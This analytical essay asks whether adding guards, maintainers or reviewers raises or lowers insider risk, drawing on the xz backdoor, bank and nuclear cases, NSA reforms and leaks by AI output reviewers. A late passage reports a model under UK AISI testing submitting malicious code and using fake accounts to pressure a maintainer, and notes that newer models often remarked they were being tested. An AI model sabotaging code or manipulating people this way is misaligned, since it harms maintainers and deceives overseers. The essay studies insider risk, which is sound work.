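Bunn's example of nineteen loyal guards against one traitor assumes that the loyal guards get a chance to defeat the traitor. When two of Indira Gandhi's guards shot her, the others could only arrest them afterwards. In the debates of the Rajya Sabha (1986), India's upper house, one member, Jagjit Singh Aurora, complained that Gandhi's guard had looked for cover instead of jumping in front of her. Aurora blamed poor training and said that the capital's police had enough officers. Better training might have helped against a gunman in a crowd, but it is hard to see what a bodyguard could do about two colleagues firing from beside a gate.

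The case is a weaker example of Sagan's argument than it first appears. Satwant Singh, the newcomer, fired most of the bullets, but Beant Singh had been guarding Gandhi since before the reinforcement and, at that distance, might have killed her without help. Still, Satwant Singh's presence made the attack more likely to succeed and perhaps easier to go through with. The prosecution argued that Kehar Singh, an uncle of Beant Singh's wife, had drawn Beant Singh into religious extremism, and Satwant Singh through him. If so, Satwant Singh was loyal when he arrived and a colleague recruited him afterwards, so no background check at hiring could have detected the threat.

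Even the number of disloyal guards is uncertain. The trial judge and the High Court also sentenced Balbir Singh, a third police officer from the residence, to death, but the Supreme Court acquitted him.

### The helper who joined xz

The most elaborate known attempt to become an added insider took place on a public software mailing list. It concerned xz, a file-compression program that most versions of the Linux operating system include. For years Lasse Collin maintained xz alone and unpaid. A maintainer decides which changes go into a program and publishes new versions, and so holds both approval and editing power.

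In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin useful corrections. The following year, other accounts complained that Collin worked too slowly and pressed for a new maintainer. Collin replied that xz was an unpaid hobby and mentioned long-term mental health problems. The complaining accounts had almost no history elsewhere, and investigators later suspected that they belonged to the same operation as Jia Tan. Collin gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing new versions.

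In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor. On some Linux systems, the backdoor would have let anyone with a secret key run commands through the program that handles remote logins. Jia Tan had also used the position to weaken the checks. Part of the malicious code was in the packages that users download but not in the public record of the source code, where other programmers would be more likely to read it. Months earlier, Jia Tan had asked an automated testing service to switch off a feature that might have exposed the backdoor.

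Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who didn't work on xz, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and published a warning on 29 March. The backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few of the stable versions that most servers use.

The formulas for *q* treat a new reviewer as a random draw from the population, but Jia Tan was not one. If the complaints were part of the plan, the attacker helped create the vacancy and then filled it. A position with access will attract people who want to misuse it, especially when the employer is in a hurry, so the next recruit can be far more likely to be compromised than the average person already there.

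In one case in RAND's collection, a supervisor at an armoured-car company got his son a job under a false name because the son had a criminal record in another state. The two then overpowered the other guard in the son's truck and took the money.

The attacker exploited Collin's exhaustion, and several established maintainers would have been harder to pressure, so the case doesn't show that he should have carried on alone. The damage was possible because either maintainer could publish a version without the other's approval. Under a 2-of-2 rule, Jia Tan would have needed Collin to approve the version containing the backdoor, though Collin might have missed it because it was very well hidden.

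### Two employees and two families

At the Northern Bank in Belfast, two members of staff had to work together to open the vault. In December 2004 a gang, some dressed as police officers, went to the homes of two employees who could do this and took their families hostage. The two went to work the next day, said nothing to their colleagues, and helped the gang take about £26 million that evening.

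The second keyholder gave little protection once the robbers held both families. A colleague normally protects a vault by noticing that something is wrong and raising the alarm, but here both keyholders already knew, and raising the alarm would have endangered their families. In the earlier calculation, *d* fell to zero for both people at the same time. More careful hiring would not have changed this, because robbers can coerce even loyal employees by threatening their families.

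The robbery also shows how hard it can be to classify a case. Prosecutors later charged one of the two employees, Chris Ward, with helping the gang, and claimed that the kidnapping of his family was a sham. Ward denied it, and in 2008 a court cleared him. If the charge had been true, the robbery would have belonged with the cases of bribed insiders.

How often robbers use this method is unclear. Hoffman and colleagues thought insiders were more likely to be bribed than coerced into helping, and found no case in which insiders had forced a colleague into a conspiracy. Bunn and Sagan cite an earlier RAND study which concluded that coercion often works when criminals try it. These views could both be true, because bribery is easier and less dangerous than holding two households overnight, but a gang that expects a bribe to fail can use coercion instead.

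### Insiders whom somebody caught

None of RAND's 62 short descriptions mentions a colleague who stopped the crime, but people outside the group stopped or exposed some of these crimes. Audits and accounting checks exposed four of the 12 conspiracies among insiders, including the coin ring at the Federal Reserve and the false totals at the post office. New York detectives stopped an armoured-car employee and two accomplices from stealing more than $1.2 billion in stock certificates. Freund, who found the xz backdoor, was also an outsider to that project. These outsiders could check the insiders' work without depending on them, and had not spent years getting to like them.

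Colleagues sometimes expose an insider, though not always quickly. In 1996 an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency reported suspicions about a colleague, Ana Montes, who was spying for Cuba. An investigator interviewed Montes but took the matter no further, and she remained at the agency until the FBI arrested her in September 2001.

Camp and Williams included Montes in a comparison of ten spies with seven insider cases at nuclear and radiological sites. Only three of the spies worked in places with a strong habit of reporting concerns, and two of those three investigations ended well, for instance with a successful prosecution. None of the seven sites had such a habit. At one Russian plant, a group that included the head of isotope production stole part of an isotope solution and replaced it with distilled water. Other workers knew but excused the theft, saying there was no other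 way to make money. These cases are too few to show that reporting makes the difference, and Camp and Williams already knew how each case had ended when they judged how strong the habit was.

The bigger problem may be that people notice warning signs and don't act on them. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insider computer sabotage in which 97 per cent of the saboteurs had worried a supervisor or co-worker beforehand, but the organisation had ignored the signs. They also describe Sharif Mobley, a labourer who worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008. Mobley called colleagues infidels and told fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required his co-workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none did. Yemen arrested Mobley in 2010 over alleged links to al-Qaeda.

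So *d* is the chance that a colleague notices, multiplied by the chance that the colleague reports it and the chance that someone acts in time. Suppose that colleagues notice 90 per cent of betrayals and report half of those, and that managers act in time on 70 per cent of the reports. Then *d* is only about 32 per cent, and it must exceed 50 per cent for a pair to be safer than one person. An employer could raise it above that threshold by getting colleagues to report 80 per cent of what they notice, even if they noticed no more than before.

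The people who receive the reports may also be insiders. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow for much of his FBI career, worked in the part of the bureau that hunted spies. According to Bunn and Sagan, he could search the FBI's internal database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him.

### What the case records leave out

A collection like RAND's can be misleading because crimes enter it when safeguards fail. Suppose that 1,000 sites have one guard each and 10,000 sites have two. Every guard has a 1 per cent chance of attempting a theft in a given year, and in a pair the other guard stops four attempts out of five. The sites with one guard suffer 10 thefts a year, while the sites with two suffer about 40 because there are ten times as many of them. Each site with two guards is less than half as likely to suffer a theft as a site with one, but anyone who collected press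 reports would find that four thefts out of five happened at sites with two guards, and might well blame the second guard.

If the numbers were different, readers of the same records could just as easily miss a real danger. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was selective and could not support predictions about who might turn.

The study's list of what employers did afterwards is the closest it comes to testing whether adding people raises the risk. The electronics company stopped letting guards work alone. An armoured-car company put an extra supervisor on every shift. A museum whose security guard had stolen from a storage locker probably changed its routines too, and one museum in the study more than tripled its guard force. These managers evidently did not think that extra insiders would make things worse. A state lottery whose staff had rigged a draw invited an accountant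 and a group of senior citizens to watch every drawing, without giving them any control over the machine. A naval depot, by contrast, had a computer check transactions instead of a person.

RAND did not report whether theft fell at any of these places. The museum that tripled its guards also stopped hiring them from outside companies, trained them longer and vetted them more thoroughly, so even a large drop in theft would not have shown that adding guards caused it.

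### A survey with a denominator

Surveys avoid part of this problem because they also count people who have done nothing wrong. One example is a survey by the UK fraud prevention service Cifas, *One in eight workers (13%) admit to selling company logins* (2026). If the headline is true, it would put the yearly chance of compromise at 13 per cent, more than ten times the 1 per cent used in most of the calculations above.

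But the text below the headline defines the 13 per cent as people who had either sold their login details to a former colleague in the past 12 months *or knew someone who had*, so the figure can include honest people who only knew about a sale. Cifas' *A fifth of UK employees admit to ‘moonlighting’ for a competitor* (2025) reports that the figures come from a polling company's July 2025 survey of 2,000 UK employees at companies with at least 1,000 staff. That earlier announcement also describes the 13 per cent as employees who "admit" to it. On the web page for the full report, Cifas gives the proportion as "An eighth (18%)", which cannot be right, since an eighth is 12.5 per cent.

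A rough calculation shows how much the wording matters. Suppose that each respondent would know about a sale by any of 20 colleagues, and that sellers are spread evenly. Each respondent then answers yes if at least one of 21 people, including themselves, has sold a login. If a share *s* of employees sell logins each year, the proportion answering yes is 1 − (1 − *s*)²¹. This equals 13 per cent when *s* is about 0.7 per cent. If respondents would know about 100 colleagues, *s* falls to about 0.14 per cent. The true rate could be higher than either figure, because some sellers will have lied to the pollsters and colleagues probably never hear about most sales.

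Cifas also asked whether selling a login was justifiable. Three quarters of respondents said it was completely unjustified, and 13 per cent thought it justifiable. The share who thought it justifiable was 32 per cent among senior managers, 43 per cent among top executives and 81 per cent among business owners. These groups may have been small, and business owners must be an odd group in a survey of employees at large companies. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for any employer who relies on senior staff to supervise reviewers, because a manager who thinks selling a login is justifiable is unlikely to punish someone else for it.

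For the illustrative review team without the blind spot, the best number of reviewers would be three if 0.7 per cent of them are compromised each year and four if 0.14 per cent are. An employer who took the headline figure of 13 per cent at face value would have hired only one.

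## Leaks, bribery and pressure among people who review AI outputs

Evidence about people who review AI outputs comes mostly from journalists, company statements and the notices that firms must send after a data breach. The crimes RAND studied and the Cifas survey did not concern these reviewers. Cases involving reviewers often became public because a reviewer talked to a reporter, which someone who sold the same material would not do.

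### A contractor's login

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to a few dozen organisations, to help them secure their systems. Outsiders were using it the same day, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They belonged to a private Discord channel whose members collect information about unreleased AI models. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group used that person's credentials and worked out where the model was by using details that hackers had stolen from Mercor, a company that hires raters for AI developers.

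The Next Web reported that Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's systems. There is no sign that any user's data leaked. The group gained the use of a restricted model, and Bloomberg's source said that its members kept using it, though not for cyberattacks.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, quotes David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, whose argument is very close to Sagan's. Lindner said that thousands of people across the chosen companies probably had access to Mythos, that each additional person made a leak more likely, and that a leak was nearly inevitable.

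Whether it was inevitable depends on how often such people leak. Among 2,000 people, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 0.8 per cent at the rate Grimes estimated from PRISM, 39 per cent at the FBI rate, and practically 100 per cent at the rate for the 28 hair examiners. Lindner's explanation also fits this case badly. The reported route ran through a contractor that evaluated the model, so inviting fewer companies would have made no difference. But the contractor's employee was still an added insider, because the contractor had access in order to check the model.

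### A rating firm that lost its raters' data

Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. One of them, a writer who uses the pseudonym Katya, had to agree to a background check and install monitoring software. Managers called the AI developer only "the client". Katya's second project was to grade what seemed to be real users' conversations with a chatbot, many of them from people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. The offer arrived on a Sunday evening, and training was due to start 45 minutes after signing. This is the sort of hurry that worried Bunn, although Mercor had presumably vetted Katya for the first project.

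In March 2026 Mercor had data stolen without any of its raters doing anything wrong. Hackers had hidden malicious code in LiteLLM, a free tool that programmers use to connect their software to AI services. The code collected passwords and keys from companies that installed the tool. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) traces the tampering to credentials stolen from one of LiteLLM's maintainers. According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), the intruder had access to some of the company's systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data.

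How much data the attackers took from Mercor is disputed. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have as much as four terabytes, most of it supposedly video interviews and identity documents. Mercor (2026) said that the breach affected sensitive information about only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. The State of Indiana's list of data breaches puts the total at 21,677 people, while a lawsuit alleged more than 40,000. Indiana's figure is probably closer to the truth, because the lawsuit dates from 1 April, long before Mercor finished its investigation.

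The known victims here were the reviewers. If the hackers' account is right, much of the stolen data existed only because Mercor had interviewed applicants on video and checked their identities. Vetting makes a firm less likely to hire a dishonest rater, but it also creates a file on every applicant, which someone can steal. Mercor has far more people signed up than it uses in any one week.

AI developers were more worried about their own secrets. A rating firm learns how its clients choose and label their training data, so one breach can expose several competitors. A Meta spokesman confirmed that the company had paused its work with Mercor, according to a news report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI investigated but did not pause its work. In June Mercor said that the impact on clients had been very limited because many of them use their own platforms for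 the work, and that all the leading AI labs had since given it more work. But if Bloomberg's source is right, details from Mercor helped the Discord group find Mythos, so even a small loss of client information may have mattered a great deal.

Mercor says it has audited the outside software it relies on, and now changes its keys regularly and monitors its systems around the clock. It offered the affected raters two years of free credit monitoring.

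### What reviewers saw, and what they passed on

In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers reported that contractors in Kenya were watching footage from Meta's smart glasses to help train its AI. Some of the footage showed people undressing or in the bathroom. One worker said, "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies" (Fortune, 2026). The wearers had agreed to share data for AI training, but other people in the footage may not have.

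Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, employed the workers. According to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses*, Meta then ended its contract with Sama, and 1,108 workers got six days' notice. A class action and investigations by UK and Kenyan regulators followed.

These workers told journalists what they could see, which is different from passing on the footage, and users had good reason to want to know. But whatever Meta's motive for ending the contract, other reviewers may conclude that speaking up could lead to a thousand colleagues losing their jobs. They would then also be less likely to report a dishonest colleague, which would lower *d*, the chance that someone catches a betrayal in time.

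Discord had disclosed a more damaging loss in October 2025. It said someone had broken into a customer-support contractor's systems and may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' passports, driving licences and other official documents. The contractor used these photos to review users' appeals against decisions about their age. Discord cut off the contractor's access and identified the company as 5CA. 5CA denied that its systems had been hacked or that it had handled the documents, so the cause remains unclear.

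In the Discord case, the added check created the material that leaked. Users had to send in a passport only because Discord offered them a second, human review. Either software or a person could have made the original decision, so the case may not involve AI.

Two months earlier, four contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbot had told Business Insider that they repeatedly saw users' names, phone numbers and email addresses. Two of them had seen selfies, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*. Meta had hired them through two rating platforms, Alignerr and Scale AI's Outlier, to help improve the chatbot. They said Meta's projects contained more unredacted personal data than similar work for other clients (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*).

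Meta defended the arrangement, saying that it limited the personal information contractors saw but allowed them some of it on projects about personalisation. A rater can't judge whether an answer suits a particular user without knowing something about that user. The number of people affected is unknown, because the reports give no total. The chatbot had a billion monthly users, but contractors read only some of the conversations.

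In June 2025 Business Insider found instructions for Scale AI's projects in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. They ran to thousands of pages and included confidential material about work for Google, Meta and xAI. Some files listed contractors' private email addresses. Some could also be edited by anyone with the link, so a stranger could in principle have changed the instructions that raters followed. Scale AI said it was investigating and switched off public sharing. The firm may have left its files open because an open link is a convenient way to reach thousands of freelancers who come and go.

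In two earlier cases, reviewers did pass on the material itself. In December 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that 15 images from robot vacuum cleaners, including one of a woman on the toilet, had ended up in online groups. The manufacturer, iRobot, had placed these test versions in the homes of employees and paid volunteers in 2020. Workers in Venezuela were labelling the images for Scale AI to help the vacuums recognise objects, and shared some of them in closed groups where they discussed their work. iRobot had sent Scale AI more than two million images. iRobot said it was ending its relationship with the service provider responsible.

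In July 2019 the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than a thousand recordings from Google's voice assistant through a contractor who reviewed them. The assistant had made some of the recordings by mistake. VRT tracked down some of the speakers using addresses they had mentioned. Google used reviewers to improve its speech recognition, and said they heard about 0.2 per cent of recordings. It said the reviewer had broken its security rules, and it suspended the reviews in the EU.

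Other companies used people in the same way. Smith recalls that Apple's contractors regularly heard very private recordings from Siri, that Amazon had thousands of people reviewing clips from Alexa, and that contractors for Microsoft often heard children's voices. Facebook paid contractors to transcribe users' audio chats. Some of them worked for the outsourcing company TaskUs, whose staff could not publicly name the client and called it "Prism", according to Fortune (2019). Facebook said the users had opted in to transcription, but paused the practice.

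### Paying support staff and moderators

TaskUs was also involved in the best-known recent bribery case, which did not involve AI. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support agents to copy customers' details, including names, addresses, account balances and images of identity documents. The criminals wanted to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into sending them money. The agents could not access customers' funds, so the bribes bought only view access.

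Coinbase told the authorities in Maine that the theft affected 69,461 people. The criminals demanded $20 million to keep it secret. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to their arrest. It dismissed the agents, promised to repay customers who had been tricked, and estimated that the incident would cost it between $180 million and $400 million.

In June 2025 Reuters reported that part of the breach involved a TaskUs employee in India, whom the company had caught photographing her work screen with her own phone. A later lawsuit alleged that she was paid $200 a picture and that her phone held data on more than 10,000 customers. If so, one person collected data on roughly one in seven of the people affected. Paying per picture would have protected the buyer from being cheated, which was a risk for bribers in Schickora's game.

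Other insiders took bribes to misuse their powers rather than to leak data. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2022 that Meta had fired or disciplined more than two dozen employees and contractors in about a year for improperly taking over or restoring users' accounts. They had misused an internal tool for helping people who were locked out, and some had taken thousands of dollars in bribes. Some were contracted security guards. Unlike the guards in Sagan's argument, these guards could do this harm only because Meta had given them a tool they didn't need for guarding.

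Employees can also be bribed to delete content. In 2012 the Chinese search company Baidu dismissed four employees for deleting posts in return for money, and police arrested three of them.

Someone who reviews flagged AI chats has similar powers to the bribed staff if they can read the conversation, dismiss the flag or lift a ban, though none of these bribes concerned an AI output. The cases don't show whether a second reviewer would have helped. As far as the reports show, the bribed staff could copy, restore or delete without a colleague's consent, so they didn't have to recruit a partner, whereas players in the laboratory games did.

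### Pressure from software and from rebels

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5, a later version of Mythos, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the human maintainer reviewing it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was testing the model with internet access on and the safeguards against hacking off. The institute described the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, and said that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

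The method resembles the complaints that wore down Lasse Collin before the xz backdoor. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model its target was a real person unconnected with the test, the model attacked no less often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also mentioned more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much safer they would be outside a test.

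A model can write to two maintainers with little more effort than to one, so adding a second would hinder this kind of pressure less than it would hinder bribery. The second maintainer would still be useful if both had to approve the code, since either might recognise the accounts as fake.

People have also put pressure on whole teams. In December 2024 Reuters reported on court papers from moderators in Kenya who had removed Facebook posts by an Ethiopian rebel group, the Oromo Liberation Army. The moderators said the rebels had told them to stop or face dire consequences, and one described a message that listed moderators' names and addresses. They also said that their employer, Sama, at first accused them of making up the threats, but later moved one moderator, whom the rebels had publicly identified, to a safe house.

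These claims come from a lawsuit against Meta and its contractors, and the posts were not written by AI. If the claims are true, someone with a single list could threaten several reviewers at once, much as the Belfast gang coerced both keyholders on the same night. Requiring more of the people on the list to agree before a post stayed up would have done little to protect them.

### Many leakers or one open system

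The number of people with access clearly mattered in some of these cases. The Google reviewer, the vacuum labellers and Coinbase's agents passed on what their jobs allowed them to see, and everyone else with the same access could have done the same. At Mercor and Scale AI, the weakness was in a company's systems. If Mercor had employed half as many raters, the hackers would still have got in, although they would have found fewer people's records. The Mythos case involved both kinds of weakness, because the group needed one person's login and information from another company's breach.

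The two routes also differ in how much gets out. As an invented example, suppose a rating firm holds a million conversations and hackers have a 2 per cent chance each year of copying them all. Hacking would then expose an average of 20,000 conversations a year, however many raters the firm has. If each rater also has a 0.01 per cent chance of leaking everything he or she can open, the average number leaked by raters depends heavily on how much each of them can open.

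| Raters | Chance that at least one leaks | Average leaked by raters if each can open only their own share | Average leaked by raters if each can open everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 100 | about 1,000 |
| 100 | 1% | 100 | about 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 100 | about 95,000 |

When raters divide the conversations among them, a larger team is more likely to include a leaker, but each leaker has less to leak, so the average number of conversations leaked stays the same. If three raters read each conversation so that the firm can take a majority vote, the average rises to about 300, still far below the 20,000 from hackers. When every rater can open every conversation, the average grows almost in proportion to the team and exceeds the figure for hackers at a team size of about 200.

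Coinbase's case was probably closer to the last column, since support agents usually have to look up whichever customer contacts them. If raters see only the conversations on their own task list, hiring more of them to share the same work adds little to the expected loss, and the firm's security matters far more than the number of raters.

Real figures are hard to put into a table like this because companies rarely publish how many reviewers they have. Coinbase disclosed how many customers were affected but not how many agents had taken bribes. The figure of 1,108 for Sama counts workers who lost their jobs, some of whom may never have seen intimate footage. The published figure for Amazon in 2019 is "thousands".

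Even a published total can be ambiguous. Mercor's two figures, 30,000 people a week and nearly five million experts, differ by a factor of more than 160. If one rater leaked a client's conversations in a given year, the rate would be 33 per million using the first figure and 0.2 per million using the second. Grimes's PRISM rate was 4.09 per million, so Mercor's raters would look about eight times as likely to leak as the NSA's staff using the first figure, and about a twentieth as likely using the second.

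## Access rules in nuclear security and AI development

The access rules at organisations that hold uranium, state secrets or AI models reflect how many people those organisations decided to trust. The rules also reflect cost and lobbying, so they are weaker evidence of insider risk than a measured rate of betrayal. But few insider cases at nuclear sites are public, and the people who write the rules have probably seen more of them than outside researchers have.

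### Keeping the list short

In *Preliminary Results from a Comparative Analysis of Counterintelligence and Insider Threat Mitigation*, Camp and Williams describe current nuclear practice as aiming to reduce the number of people with authorised access and to make it as hard as possible for any of them to do harm.

The IAEA advises operators to keep the number of people with access to each sensitive area to the minimum necessary. It also advises them to divide places, duties, working hours and information so that one insider is unlikely to have everything needed for a crime. For example, if one employee can open the vault and another keeps the inventory, a thief in either job needs the other's help or a forged record.

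American nuclear plants must keep a list of who may enter each "vital area", where the most safety-critical equipment is. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Insider Mitigation Program* (2022), a manager must renew the list at least every 31 days, and it may include only people who currently need to go in and staff who would respond to an emergency. Frequent renewal matters most where people change jobs often. If ten people a month stop needing access, a monthly review leaves about five unnecessary names on the list on average, and a yearly review leaves about sixty.

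The NRC puts armed staff, people who know the plant well, and people who decide who gets access in a "critical group" that it considers riskier than other insiders. Plants must recheck this group's criminal and credit records every three years. Bunn and Sagan's guide for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences quotes a Russian security manager who called guards "the most dangerous internal adversaries". In April 2003, the same month it raised the design basis threat, the NRC ordered plants to carry out the basic insider checks, such as drug tests and yearly reviews by a supervisor. So it was already preparing for disloyal staff while plants were hiring more guards, sixteen months before Sagan's article appeared.

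The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now wants to relax some of these rules. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), proposed in June, would drop the repeat credit checks, as well as the yearly review for anyone whose supervisor sees them often enough to form an opinion. It would require audits of contractors' access programmes every two years instead of every year. Plants that joined a government service that automatically reports new arrests, such as the FBI's, could check criminal records and renew the vital-area list less often. The whole package, which also covers areas such as drug testing, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years.

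An automatic arrest report is a sensible and probably faster replacement for a repeated criminal check. But it works poorly as a substitute for renewing the list, because it doesn't show when someone has changed jobs and no longer needs to enter the room.

### Two people in the room

The two-person rule seems to conflict with keeping the list of people with access short. If one technician used to handle uranium alone, the plant now has to trust two, but neither can take any without the other seeing.

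The IAEA requires both people to have a clear view of each other and of the material, and enough training to recognise a wrong move and report it in time. The second person is therefore a skilled insider, whose knowledge would also help them steal the material. A cleaner would be a safer person to add but could not tell a theft from a routine transfer. Similarly, a colleague who watches an engineer copy files has to understand the commands. The IAEA warns that escorting people is not enough to protect computer systems, and that someone with privileged access may be able to attack several separate systems at once remotely.

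The IAEA adds that the rule works only while the partners do not become complacent, for instance through long friendship, and advises managers to rotate them. This agrees with the bribery and dice games, in which partners who could talk or who stayed together were often more corrupt. The IAEA also accepts other forms of constant surveillance, including automated ones. A camera does not put a second person near the uranium, although somebody still has to respond to what it records.

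Even the nuclear industry does not apply the rule universally. Lyman (2013) reports in *The NRC and Nuclear Terrorism* that the US Department of Energy had used it for decades, but the NRC had never imposed an explicit and comprehensive version on the plants it regulates. The NRC's staff proposed one in 2011, estimating that it would cost $165,000 at the three plants with the most dangerous material, one of them still under construction, and about $550,000 at eight others. Two commissioners questioned its value. The commission later insisted on a cost-benefit analysis, and in November 2013 the staff postponed the rule indefinitely.

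Lyman, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists and strongly favoured the rule, thought nobody could sensibly put a monetary value on preventing the theft of enough material for a bomb. That reasoning would justify the price of almost any precaution, but the prices here were very low. The commissioners and the industry apparently worried about cost and usefulness, and none of the objections Lyman reports was Sagan's concern about extra insiders.

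The rule's main weakness is that both people can be compromised. In 1998 a group of insiders at a large Russian nuclear weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, possibly enough for a bomb. Camp and Williams also describe a study of 23 high-value heists in which coerced insiders were the most common kind of inside help. Like the Northern Bank robbery, that finding is a warning for any two-person system. It conflicts with the view of Hoffman and colleagues, who thought bribery more likely than coercion. The difference may arise because only the largest hauls justify the trouble of taking hostages.

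### The NSA after Snowden

In 2013 the US National Security Agency tried both to reduce the number of people with access and to make them work in pairs. Edward Snowden had been one of the agency's roughly 1,000 system administrators. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, a contractor in Hawaii, clearly Snowden, took about 1.5 million sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013.

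The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, announced that an administrator would be able to access or move key information only with another administrator present. Schneier's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* quotes a report that the agency had locked its server rooms, now required two people to enter them, and had some 15,000 sites to fix. That August, The Fiscal Times reported that Alexander had also said the NSA was cutting its system administrators by about 90 per cent. Machines would do much of their work. The Washington Times (2013) reported that the cuts would take place over the coming years.

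Schneier, in *Protecting Against Leakers*, thought the best defence was to need fewer trusted people, and warned that two-person control can double the cost of staff. If each administrator has a 0.1 per cent chance of betraying the organisation in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent among 1,000 administrators and 9.5 per cent among 100. Giving each of the 100 a partner raises the number of people to 200 and the chance to 18 per cent. But if partners stop four betrayals out of five, the chance of a successful one is only about 4 per cent, so in this example most of the reduction from 63 per cent comes from having fewer administrators.

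The example omits what happens to the work of the 900 who leave. If each remaining administrator controls ten times as many machines, a traitor is less likely but can take ten times as much, and the average loss might not fall. The NSA would need to automate the work without letting the remaining administrators read the data.

The results fell well short of the plan. Snowden's leak led the NSA to start 40 security projects, and by June 2015 it had told Congress that 34 were complete. In August 2016, the Department of Defense Inspector General finished a secret audit of seven of the 40. A redacted version became public in June 2017 after a Freedom of Information Act request (Government Executive, 2017).

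| Project | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| New system with tiers of access for administrators | Done |
| Count administrators and remove access they did not need | Done |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done |
| Two-stage login for administrators | Partly done |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not done effectively |
| Fewer privileged users | Not done effectively |
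| Fewer people allowed to move files on removable media | Not done effectively |

The auditors found server racks and other sensitive equipment unlocked inside the data centres at three of the four sites they visited. Requiring people to enter in pairs gives little protection if one of them can later reach into any rack while the other isn't looking.

It is unclear whether the NSA ever made its 90 per cent cut. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported from the same audit that the agency had cut its number of administrators, but the audit also found that the agency had not reduced the number of privileged users. Both findings could be true, since privileged users may include people who are not system administrators. The NSA couldn't resolve this because it had no reliable count from before the leaks. Its officials told the auditors that they had lost the spreadsheet they used to track privileged users,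 according to the Washington Free Beacon.

The two-person rule also took far longer to implement than Alexander's announcement suggested. Defense One (2019) reported that the NSA's inspector general had found data centres and equipment rooms without proper two-person controls. *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues* (Burgess, 2022) listed the same failing more than eight years after Snowden's disclosures. The agency had an enormous budget and a strong reason to act, so a company that announces a two-person rule should probably expect to take years to implement it.

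The changes also would not have stopped every kind of leak. In 2017 Reality Winner, a linguist working for an NSA contractor, printed a classified report and mailed it to a news site. A rule for administrators did not apply to her because she was not one. The agency's logs did help investigators afterwards by showing that six people had printed the report. The FBI found that, of the six, only Winner had emailed the news site from a work computer. The search would have been much slower if six hundred people had printed the report.

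### Who can reach a model's weights

AI developers have begun to borrow these rules to protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, is the usual starting point. It lists 38 ways to attack weights and describes five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the most capable governments. Its most urgent recommendations include keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, which the IAEA also prioritises, and setting up a programme against insider threats.

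Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers to RAND's security levels, and its 2025 versions recommend higher levels for models with more dangerous abilities. OpenAI reportedly applies a division of information like the IAEA's to its software engineers. According to a July 2025 Financial Times report, the company had restricted information about new models to small groups, and staff working on one model had to check that colleagues belonged to the group before discussing it in shared office space.

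Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to model weights, as one of more than 100 security controls. That month it also removed "sophisticated insiders" from the threats that its security standard for the models had to stop. The term meant people who had lasting access to the systems that process the weights, or who could request it. Two-party authorisation makes it harder for such a person to steal the weights, but the company evidently did not want to promise that it would be enough. Developers revise these policies often, so the May 2025 terms may already be out of date.

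Rules for protecting model weights apply only partly to people who review outputs. Anthropic's controls included limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which work because weights are so large. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte of weights would take more than eleven days to copy, long enough for somebody to notice. A ten-kilobyte conversation would take a hundredth of a second, and a reviewer could simply remember the important part. A developer can also run a model for millions of users while giving hardly anyone access to the weights, but a reviewer has to see at least some of a conversation to judge it.

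### A law that requires a second checker

The EU's AI Act requires two people to check a face match because, according to its introductory text, an incorrect match can have serious consequences for the person identified. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, add a second person mainly to stop theft. Under the same introductory text, the two people may come from different organisations, one of them can be the system's operator, and it could be enough for the system to log their separate verifications automatically. The Act's logging rules require these systems to record who the checkers were.

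Lawmakers have postponed the requirement from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Police and migration authorities are exempt only where EU or national law considers the second check disproportionate. The exception still covers the settings where a false match may do the most harm, for example by leading to a wrongful arrest or a refusal at the border. It might be reasonable when an officer has only seconds to act, but even then the officer can ask the person for identification before doing anything drastic.

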